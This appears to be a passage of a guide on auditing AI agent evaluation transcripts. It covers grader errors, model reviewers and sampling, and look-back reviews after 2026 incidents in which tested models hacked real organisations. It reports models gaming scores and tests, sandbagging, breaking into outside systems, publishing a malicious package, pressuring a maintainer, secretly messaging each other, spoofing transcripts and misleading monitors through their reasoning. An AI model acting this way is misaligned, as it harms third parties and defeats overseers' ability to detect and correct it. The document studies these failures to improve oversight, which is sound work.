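Kirgis and colleagues also collected faults that other evaluators had found in transcripts. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks that METR uses, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. Kirgis and colleagues also report a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, where corrections by Kapoor's team raised its score by 17 percentage points.

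Missing tools can lower scores by similar amounts. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI systems, raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing software packages that the standard scaffold lacked. In many agent evaluations, errors in using tools account for more than half of the failed tasks.

Some of the behaviour they list did not affect a score. In one METR test, o3 looked for a solution that had leaked into the task's metadata but did not find it. It received the same grade as an honest failure, but the attempt matters to anyone judging whether the model can be trusted.

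### An audit of 150 failures in computer use

Most of these examples came from people looking for problems, so they don't show how common wrong verdicts are. For *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) sampled more systematically, drawing 150 public runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, spread across agents and types of application. In these benchmarks, agents operate websites, business software or a desktop computer.

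GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each reviewed every run, including its screenshots, without seeing the other's labels. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs: all 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, and a sample of 30 on which they had agreed. A majority vote settled any disagreement between the groups. For the other 46 runs, the researchers accepted the models' shared answer.

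They concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 runs (10.7%) the grader had rejected a successful result, and in seven (4.7%) the task was broken. In another five runs there was too little evidence to decide.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Grader errors | Broken tasks | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
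| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed five recommended books, but the grader failed it. In AssistantBench, which uses the open web, an agent looking for a restaurant met a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. One OSWorld task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

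The sample from each benchmark is too small to rank the benchmarks by error rate. WorkArena had no errors in 24 runs, but that is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%, since (1 − 0.12)²⁴ is roughly 5%. The overall interval accounts only for sampling error and assumes that every final label is correct. On the 104 runs that all four reviewers saw, their individual estimates of the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. That range probably exaggerates the uncertainty, because the 104 runs included every one on which the models disagreed.

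Dong and colleagues also repeated the models' reviews without screenshots. The number of grader errors detected fell from 14 to 8 for one model and from 10 to 6 for the other. An evaluator who stores only text from such runs would miss many of the errors.

The audit covered only failures, so it could reveal reasons to raise a score but not to lower one. Auditing successes can also reveal large errors. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used a model to review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. That figure depends on the model's classifications and applies to one agent on one benchmark.

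The airline study has the same limitation as the audit by Dong and colleagues, because its rubric does not examine runs marked as successes. Zhu and colleagues had shown that an agent could pass some of the airline tasks with an empty reply. The 40.0% may therefore include undeserved passes, and an evaluator who wants a fair score needs to read both passing and failing runs.

### A procedure for about a thousand runs

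Few evaluators can read every transcript, so they have to choose which ones people will read. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the routine behind its published time horizons. METR runs each task six times independently, for about 1,000 runs in total. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may involve cheating, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores before METR fits the time-horizon curve. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens. The runs alone should take about a day, but the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

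METR's description does not mention a random sample of the runs that nobody flagged. Adding one gives a procedure with five steps:

1. Read some transcripts by hand.
2. Apply keyword filters and other simple scripts.
3. Have a model review every run.
4. Have people review every flagged run.
5. Have people review a random sample of the unflagged runs.

Reading transcripts by hand comes first because evaluators can't write a good filter for a problem they haven't seen. Dubois and colleagues suggest that this reading include runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, runs that ended close to a limit, and runs by agents that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones.

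Keyword filters take little effort and work well on text with a fixed form, such as the error "command not found". They do worse when a model can express the same thing in many ways. Dubois and colleagues noticed unexpectedly low scores on a set of hacking challenges and searched the transcripts for refusals using the terms "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few, but other transcripts contained clear refusals that used none of these terms.

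A script can also look for patterns in what an agent does. In the computer-use audit, the most common cause of real failures was an agent repeating an action that had no effect (36 of 122 cases). One agent clicked the same button 27 times while the screen stayed the same. Dong and colleagues propose flagging repeated actions followed by an unchanged screen. They haven't tested how accurate this would be, and a slow page could cause a false alarm.

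Dubois and colleagues recommend giving the model reviewer a rubric with examples of what does and doesn't count, and an "other" category for anything unexpected. The reviewer should explain its decision before giving a label and cite the relevant lines, because reviewers sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. The prompt also has to mark where the transcript begins and ends, because in their trial the reviewer sometimes continued the hacking challenge instead of judging the transcript.

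They then tested their refusal reviewer on 400 samples that one of the researchers had labelled, and its choice among four categories matched the label 99.0% of the time. The guide names GPT-5 as the reviewer but credits this result to Claude Sonnet 4. While reading the results, the researchers noticed that their definition of a refusal still missed some models that gave up by claiming a challenge was unsolvable, so they widened it. They tested the new version on the same samples, so its result may be better than it would be on new transcripts.

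METR (2025) built MALT, a larger test for model reviewers, from 10,919 labelled transcripts. At a threshold where they wrongly flagged 5% of normal runs, the best reviewers caught 87% of cheating and 78% of sandbagging. METR chose 5% because that was roughly as many false alarms as its staff could check during an evaluation.

Suppose a model cheats in 40 of 1,000 runs. A reviewer with these error rates would flag about 35 of those 40 runs and 48 of the 960 runs without cheating. More than half of the flags would be wrong, so people need to check the flagged runs before anyone changes a score.

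Some of the misses in MALT were obvious. One agent, asked to make a program faster, changed the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. The reviewer, o4-mini, gave the run a cheating score of 0 and praised its "valid algorithmic optimizations". The 78% for sandbagging is probably optimistic too, because METR had to instruct a model to sandbag to get most of its examples, and many were easy to spot.

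The evaluator also has to decide how to score a confirmed case, and the choice can change the result a great deal. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid exploits in some runs' intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. METR's standard practice is to count such runs as failures, which gave an estimate of about 11 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them, which can look neutral, gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours) because it left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

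### How many unflagged runs to read

Suppose a fault affects one run in 1,000, and an evaluator reads 300 runs chosen at random. The chance that none of the 300 is affected is

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74.

If a fault affects 0.1% of runs, an evaluator who reads a sample of 300 would see no sign of it about three times out of four. By the 3/*n* shortcut, a clean sample of 300 only rules out rates above about 1%, ten times the true rate. For a 95% chance of including at least one affected run, the evaluator would have to read 2,995. If readers recognised the fault only 80% of the time, they would need to read 3,744 for the same chance of spotting it.

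A random sample is more useful for measuring how much a filter misses. Suppose a filter flags 400 of 10,000 runs, and people confirm the fault in 90 of them. They then read 300 of the 9,600 unflagged runs and find three more cases. The estimated number of missed cases is

3/300 × 9,600 = 96,

so the filter caught about 90 of 186 cases, a sensitivity of 48%. With only three cases in the sample, the 95% interval for the missed cases runs from about 20 to 280, and the sensitivity could be anywhere from 24% to 82%. The evaluator can't yet say whether the filter is good, but would know that reporting only 90 cases might be badly wrong.

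METR's MALT dataset has this problem. METR presumed that 8,229 of the transcripts were innocent without having people check them. From the transcripts people did check, it estimated that about 6% of these labels were wrong, which would be roughly 490 runs. By comparison, METR had found at most 184 examples of suspect behaviour in runs where it hadn't prompted the model to misbehave.

A purely random sample is an inefficient way to find faulty tasks, because a fault in a task tends to affect every attempt at it. In a set of 1,000 runs with six attempts per task, a random sample of 300 has about a 12% chance (0.7⁶) of missing a given task entirely. Reading one attempt at every task would take about 170 transcripts. But one attempt may not reveal the fault, particularly if the agent gave up early, so it is better to read one failed and one successful attempt where both exist.

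Evaluators should also keep the random sample separate from transcripts they picked for looking suspicious. Reading suspicious transcripts is the quickest way to find faults, but the share of them with a fault is a poor estimate of the share in the whole set.

### Cost and the reliability of model reviewers

One person would need about 650 hours to read the 13-million-token run that Pilditch and colleagues analysed, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. AISI still reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations. To the best of its knowledge, no cheating in those results went undetected, but AISI would not know about a well-hidden case. TNW's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports AISI's warning that manual review and automated monitoring may not keep up with more capable models.

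Critics of log analysis object that model reviewers must themselves be evaluated, and that the money might be better spent on more runs or more tasks. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model can be a poor agent and still a competent reviewer. A reviewer also processes the transcript only a few times, whereas an agent processes its growing context at every step.

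The reply about cost is convincing when the alternative is more runs of a faulty task, because extra runs would only measure the wrong thing more precisely. The reply about competence is only partly supported by their own airline study. Both models caught nearly all the faulty tasks, but one wrongly flagged 9 of the 25 sound tasks and the other flagged 12. That is accurate enough for choosing what people should read, but not for changing scores automatically.

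Running a reviewer several times measures its consistency, which is easy to mistake for accuracy. Pilditch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label the research activity in each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, and all five labels agreed for 82% of the outputs. Only two outputs received the label "hypothesising". The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or the reviewer may have missed them because it could give each output only one main label. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent.

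The agent in that run was also Claude Opus 4.7. Dubois and colleagues warn that models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models, and running the same reviewer again would not reveal this bias. A reviewer from another developer might reveal it, but comparing a sample with labels from people is safer. Evaluators need to repeat the comparison whenever they change the reviewer's model, since another model may apply the same rubric differently.

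### Privacy and access

Transcripts can contain personal data, trade secrets and benchmark answers. Dubois and colleagues advise removing personal information while preparing transcripts for analysis. Kirgis and colleagues recommend letting independent evaluators read anonymised transcripts under controlled conditions.

Redaction can also remove evidence. If a company deletes the system prompt to protect a trade secret, an outside reader may be unable to tell whether the agent broke a rule. Evaluators can limit the damage by keeping the originals under restricted access and marking in the shared copy what kind of text they removed.

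METR included only runs on already public tasks in the public version of MALT, to keep its private tasks out of future training data. Outsiders can read 7,179 of the 10,919 transcripts, but these cover only 169 of the 403 tasks.

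## Searching past runs after an assumption fails: the internet-access incidents of 2026

Evaluators usually read transcripts to check new results, but when they learn that an assumption was false, they also have to search runs and results they have already accepted. This search is a look-back review. Anthropic had to do one in the summer of 2026, when it discovered that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests it thought had no internet connection. Its first search missed one of the incidents, and it later withdrew much of its explanation of the others.

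### An open connection nobody knew about

Irregular, an outside company, builds the environments for some of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. In a typical evaluation, Claude has to break into a machine on a fictional company's network and find a flag. The prompts set no limits on where Claude could search and stated that it had no internet access, but it did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error about internet access to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew that the connection was open.

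Testing before the runs whether internet connections were blocked could have revealed the problem. But according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had largely relied on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began reviewing its past runs two days later. That same day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, so it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents. The search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have obtained internet access. Claude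 had broken into real systems in six of them.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a review of sampled transcripts had little chance of finding them. A random 1% sample would have included at least one of the six only about 6% of the time (1 − 0.99⁶). To have a 95% chance of including one, Anthropic would have had to review about 39% of the runs, or roughly 55,000.

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same victim, a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target. When the model couldn't get the flag from the intended target, it found the real company's website and broke in. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model recognised that the system was real and carried on.

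Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's database.

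The third incident involved an internal research model. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model searched for the target elsewhere. It scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's systems, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

By 30 July, Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed the intrusion.

### What the first search missed

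In August, while Anthropic was assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found another set of runs that had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts because there were so many and the company wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The agent had missed this set, which contained a fourth incident.

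This incident happened in January, about three months before the earliest of the others, and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognised that it could no longer finish and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it found a machine that belonged to an outside organisation, took control of it, and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model used up its token budget.

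The first search covered runs in which Anthropic believed that internet access was possible. It therefore depended on knowing which environments had a connection, and a mistake about that had caused the incidents. The run from the January incident was not among the 141,006 runs searched, so applying a better detector to them could not have found it.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, sub-agent logs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, that had signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. Claude reviewed all of these in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

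This result is much stronger than the first because the search started from traces of contact with the internet and covered far more runs. But it doesn't rule out faults in other environments. When Anthropic separately scanned its recent internal evaluations, it found several configuration errors that models had made use of, though none had led to a break-in outside the test environment.

Finding the known incidents again is also a weak test of the search. Even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents, a search that caught all of them could still miss up to 53% of the rest. A search with that miss rate would catch all four about 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.53)⁴ ≈ 0.05. They weren't a random sample, because Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search.

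### Did the models attack because they believed it was a simulation?

In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks mostly to the models' belief that the real systems they found were part of the exercise, since they had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access. On this account, the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning the models had done roughly what their developer wanted in a situation they misunderstood. The main evidence was the chain of thought, in which models often called the internet a simulation.

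This explanation assumed that the models' written reasons were the real reasons for their actions. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. It now blamed two forms of misalignment as well as the open connection. One was biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

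Much of the new evidence came from resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, change something it has just seen, and check whether it acts differently. If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the internet was fake, signs that the internet was real should have made an attack less likely.

Anthropic tried this at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. When signs of a real network were added, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside its test environment in about 45% of replays with or without these signs. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of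 replays.

So the model's belief did matter, since it dropped its original plan once it was certain the target was real. But it was willing to go ahead when it thought the target might well be real, and the July explanation did not account for this. That willingness was reckless, just as it is reckless to fire a gun at what might be a dummy, even if the shooter sincerely thinks it probably is one.

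Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results one at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the original model had clearly treated only about 1% that way in its reasoning during the run. This gap probably overstates the bias, because the copies weren't given the assurance that there was no internet access, and a model has some reason to trust what its operator tells it.

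Mythos 5 seems to have continued partly because it had already started. When the researchers inserted a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When it had already taken three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%.

For Opus 4.7, the simulation explanation never fitted well, because the model had written that its target was real. When the researchers interrupted the recorded attack with questions, it answered that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had permission to access the system 75% of the time. They then changed what it saw:

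| Added to the Opus 4.7 transcript | Replays in which it still engaged with the real site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing an established business | 67% |
| A banner on the site forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7's mistake was therefore about permission. It assumed that any system it could reach was part of the exercise, and it almost never questioned this.

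The July report treated it as somewhat reassuring that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped on its own when it recognised a real company. But one run is very weak evidence of how often a model will stop, and replays from that point suggest that this stop was partly luck. The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of them. If every further ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have needed about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If the chances weren't independent, it might have continued for much longer.

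The same model behaved much better when new instructions from Anthropic let it end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In replays from the point where the target had shut down, it abandoned the task within four turns every time. This suggests that some of the harm came from giving models impossible tasks and no way to stop.

These experiments have limits. The replays begin partway through a run, so the model may be continuing a pattern from earlier in that run. Anthropic also relied heavily on other models to classify the answers and could not check them all by hand. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. Anthropic used tools to interpret the models' activations and found hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down, but it treats those results as inconclusive.

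### What earlier testing had missed

Anthropic had seen no sign of misalignment this severe in its tests before release. It had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of being simulated with signs of being real and that could not be solved within its limits. After the incidents, it built such an exercise with a simulated internet and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

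The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so their rates are weaker evidence of how they would behave on a real network. The test also used an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates for all the models.

Anthropic had earlier trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without a few training tasks designed to teach the model to respect limits. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs, and employees found that version more useful. Anthropic released it, and now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. The alignment tests were too noisy to show whether the drop was real, and they didn't include the kind of situation where it might have mattered most.

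### Reading the reasoning can mislead a reviewer

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor, which reviews transcripts after a run for sabotage and extreme recklessness, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated and nobody was at risk. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, leaving only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

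Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, however. The monitor would have caught the internal research model mainly because the model's reasoning eventually described the harm. The monitor didn't flag the actions alone, perhaps because they looked like an ordinary hacking exercise. A look-back review should therefore run its model reviewer twice, once with the chain of thought and once without, and send a transcript to a person if either pass flags it.

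This weakness also applies to the search of 481 million transcripts, because a model reviewed everything the first stage flagged. That reviewer found the Mythos 5 incident again, but it could have dismissed a similar run in which the tested model argued more convincingly that nothing was real.

### Three failures of a different kind

Anthropic's models had no barrier between them and the internet, while OpenAI's models broke through one. OpenAI (2026) states that the environment for ExploitGym, a difficult test of hacking skills, provided no direct internet access. Agents could only install software packages through an internal server. If the evaluators had tested the environment by trying to open an ordinary connection, the attempt would have failed, as it should, and they would have concluded that the environment was safe.

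OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to training runs in May. Agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another on the package server, and then found a flaw that let them reach the internet through it. A team inside OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. But the leaders who dealt with an outage of the server in early July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. They had the server rebuilt, which happened to erase the messages, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July, the agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board. They then broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI discovered the activity through an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

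The agents were mostly stuck on tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating, but they kept going because they had read online that the grader also checked how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

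OpenAI searched its past training and evaluation runs with a monitor it had tuned, using what it learned from the incident, to catch more behaviour of the same kind. It found that attempts to probe the infrastructure had become more frequent during one of the training runs for the main model involved. A search limited to evaluations would have missed this. Tuning a monitor on known cases makes sense, but it doesn't show how well the monitor finds other kinds of misconduct.

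METR and Redwood Research also investigated the models' behaviour. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarises METR's findings from six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack. According to the summary, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. If an agent can interfere with the record of its own run, evaluators also need records that it can't reach, such as network logs kept on another machine.

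AISI's July incident was different again, because the internet access was intentional. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges (simulated networks for testing hacking skills) and wanted models to be able to download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took 19 actions in total against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

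Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The difference between the models is less certain than these percentages suggest, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

AISI wrongly assumed that models with alignment training would use the internet only for what the task required. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits. But agents sometimes went beyond those limits even with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt only partly explains their behavior.

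AISI's second case harmed nobody outside the test, but it affected what a result meant. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest cyber range, a well-protected network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models took over the network in every completed run, but a setup error had given them more starting access than AISI intended. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If the runs were independent, its true success rate is above about 78%, with 95% confidence. That estimate applies only to an attacker who starts with the extra access.

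An evaluator in this position can search the transcripts for any use of the extra access. A run in which the model never used it, directly or indirectly, still supports the original claim. The evaluator would need to repeat the other runs from the correct starting point. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved the range, also depends on whether Sol started with the same access.

| Case | What the evaluators assumed | What was true | What to search for in past runs |
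|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The environment had no internet connection | A configuration error left it open | Any contact with an outside system |
| OpenAI | Agents could not get past the barrier or contact one another | They did both through a shared server | Outside contact, messages between runs and tampering with shared systems |
| AISI, July | Models would use the internet only as the task required | Some targeted real people and projects | Actions beyond the task's limits |
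| AISI, December | Models began with only the intended access | A setup error gave them more | Any use of the extra access |

Anthropic's first-stage filter would have been of little use for AISI's July runs. Contact with outside systems was normal in those runs, so the filter would have flagged nearly everything. Evaluators have to work out what trace each false assumption would leave before choosing a filter.

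### How to carry out a look-back review

These cases suggest a procedure with five steps:

1. Stop the runs that depend on the failed assumption, and preserve their transcripts, machines and network logs. AISI ended all the affected runs and isolated the machines within an hour of its first alert.
2. Define the set of runs to search without relying on the belief that failed. If someone was wrong about which environments had internet access, start from every run that used the company's models, perhaps from billing or computing records. Include training runs, sub-agents and runs by outside partners.
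3. Search for direct traces of the failure. A public network address in a tool's reply is better evidence of a connection than the prompt's description of the environment or the model's opinion about it.
4. Estimate how many cases the search missed, both because a filter overlooked them and because they were never in the set.
5. Notify anyone affected as soon as there is good evidence, without waiting for the search to finish.

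The last step matters because victims may have no other way of finding out. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. It could not yet have told the fourth victim, but waiting for a complete search would have delayed the warning to the other three by weeks.

Estimating how many incidents the search missed is the hardest step when the failure is very rare. Anthropic's first stage left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. Suppose people read 3,000 of them at random and found no incident. By the 3/*n* shortcut, up to 0.1% of the unflagged transcripts, or about 472,000, could contain one. A clean sample of any practical size would therefore give almost no evidence about whether the search had missed a few incidents.

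Planted cases give a more useful estimate. The evaluator can add realistic traces of internet access to ordinary transcripts and run them through both stages of the search. As with faults planted in a grader, the results put an upper bound on the miss rate for cases of that kind. The planted cases should vary as much as possible, including some that show a connection only through an intermediate machine and some with firm statements in the reasoning that everything is simulated.

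The second stage also has to cope with false alarms. The four incidents involved seven runs among 9.2 million flagged transcripts. A reviewer that wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 1,000 would give people about 9,200 false alarms to check. Evaluators can check fewer cases by sorting them by severity, but they should still read a sample of those they rank as minor.

Planted cases can't reveal runs that nobody included in the search. To find those, evaluators need a second list of runs from an independent source. Network logs can provide one, because they record connections whether or not anyone thought the environment had internet access. Comparing the logs with the list of searched runs would show which connected runs the review had missed. Anthropic acknowledged that both it and Irregular could have examined transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

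Preparing for an outside review can have a similar effect. Anthropic found the missing transcripts because it had to assemble a new collection for METR, before METR began its investigation. The agreement, which initially runs for eight weeks, gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems in October.

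Other evaluators have also been searching their records. METR (2026) announced at the end of August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. AISI began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. Anthropic's first search shows why evaluators should search again even after a reassuring initial scan.

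### Restarting the evaluations

Before it resumed outside testing of unreleased models, Anthropic asked its partners to follow new rules. Before every evaluation, they have to confirm that the environment is cut off from the internet and check that the task has a solution. They also have to monitor the runs as they happen. They should also let the model try to escape from the environment under close supervision, ideally inside a second isolated environment. This could reveal the kind of flaw that OpenAI's agents used, which a simple connection test would miss.

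Checking that a task can be solved is now a safety measure as well as a way to get accurate scores. A dead or broken target preceded two of Anthropic's four incidents, and the discussion on OpenAI's message board was mainly about tasks that no model had solved. These cases don't show how often an impossible task leads to an attack, because nobody has counted the impossible tasks that ended harmlessly. They are still a good reason to give the model a working command for ending a broken task.

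Anthropic also wants partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that there is no access. An instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open, but a false claim of no access gives the model a reason to think that real systems are fake.

AISI's simulation with GPT-6 Astra supports this advice, since the model almost stopped attacking outside targets once its instructions explicitly ruled out internet use. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports on runs that AISI had selected as more likely to produce violations. Astra considered the limits of its task in all of these runs and tried to ask for permission in 81% of them. In 27%, it went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

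## Judging how much earlier evidence survives: reasoning scored by accident in training

Once a look-back review has shown which runs a fault affected, evaluators have to decide which earlier results they can keep. This is hardest when the fault occurred during training, because every later test is of a model trained with that fault. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported that graders had accidentally read models' chains of thought during training. Evaluators use this reasoning to judge what a model is trying to do, partly because they assume that no grader rewarded the model for making it look good.

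### Why it matters whether a grader read the reasoning

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts. Suppose a model fakes a test result and says so in its chain of thought, and a grader that reads the reasoning lowers the score. The model can then score better by no longer faking results, or by faking them without writing it down. If the grader can't detect the fake any other way, training rewards both changes equally. An evaluator who later searches the reasoning for admissions will find none in either case.

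Written reasoning is imperfect evidence even when it wasn't scored in training. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls it "a boon for AI safety researchers", but as its title indicates, models can leave things out. They can also write things that mislead investigators, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it repeatedly called the real internet a simulation.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview therefore relies on the narrower claim that if the model needs many successive steps of written reasoning to work something out, those steps should be readable. In one test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did no worse. That suggests it was not hiding useful information in the exact wording, at least in mathematics. But a model may not need many written steps for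 simple misconduct, such as deliberately doing slightly worse on a task.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI found

The same update, published in April 2026, disclosed that a technical error had let the reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected only tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research has applied the 8% figure to all three models, but Anthropic gave it only for Mythos Preview.

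There had been earlier lapses. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a separate error that exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also read Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to prevent this. That exposure came to light when METR questioned Anthropic's assurances.

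Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* gave new estimates and added more models to the list. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. The August figures count episodes that Anthropic actually trained on, which may explain why the Mythos Preview figure is below 8%. They are also lower bounds. Anthropic acknowledged that it had believed almost all the leaks were closed before finding more.

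Redwood Research reviewed an early draft of the findings from OpenAI's scan of its past training runs, and OpenAI revised the draft in response. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the affected models, the grader that could read the reasoning had scored 1.5% of trajectories. OpenAI concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability, meaning how well someone who reads a model's reasoning can detect misbehaviour.

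Five questions help to decide how much evidence survives a fault of this kind:

1. How much of the training did the fault affect, and at what stage?
2. Did it change the rewards?
3. Did the proxy measurement, here a monitorability score, move?
4. Does a rerun without the fault give a different result?
5. How small an effect could these tests have detected?

### How much the graders read and whether it changed their scores

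The share of affected episodes is, by itself, a poor measure of the damage. Errors near the end of training may matter more than the same number of errors at the start, because less training follows to undo them. The total amount of training also matters. Redwood Research guesses that GPT-5.4 Thinking's reinforcement learning might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case 1.5% would be 150 billion tokens.

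Showing a grader the reasoning does no harm if the reasoning doesn't affect its scores. OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. Graders with access agreed with graders without it about as often as two graders without access agreed when their instructions differed slightly. Any effect of the reasoning was therefore too small to distinguish from the effect of rewording the instructions.

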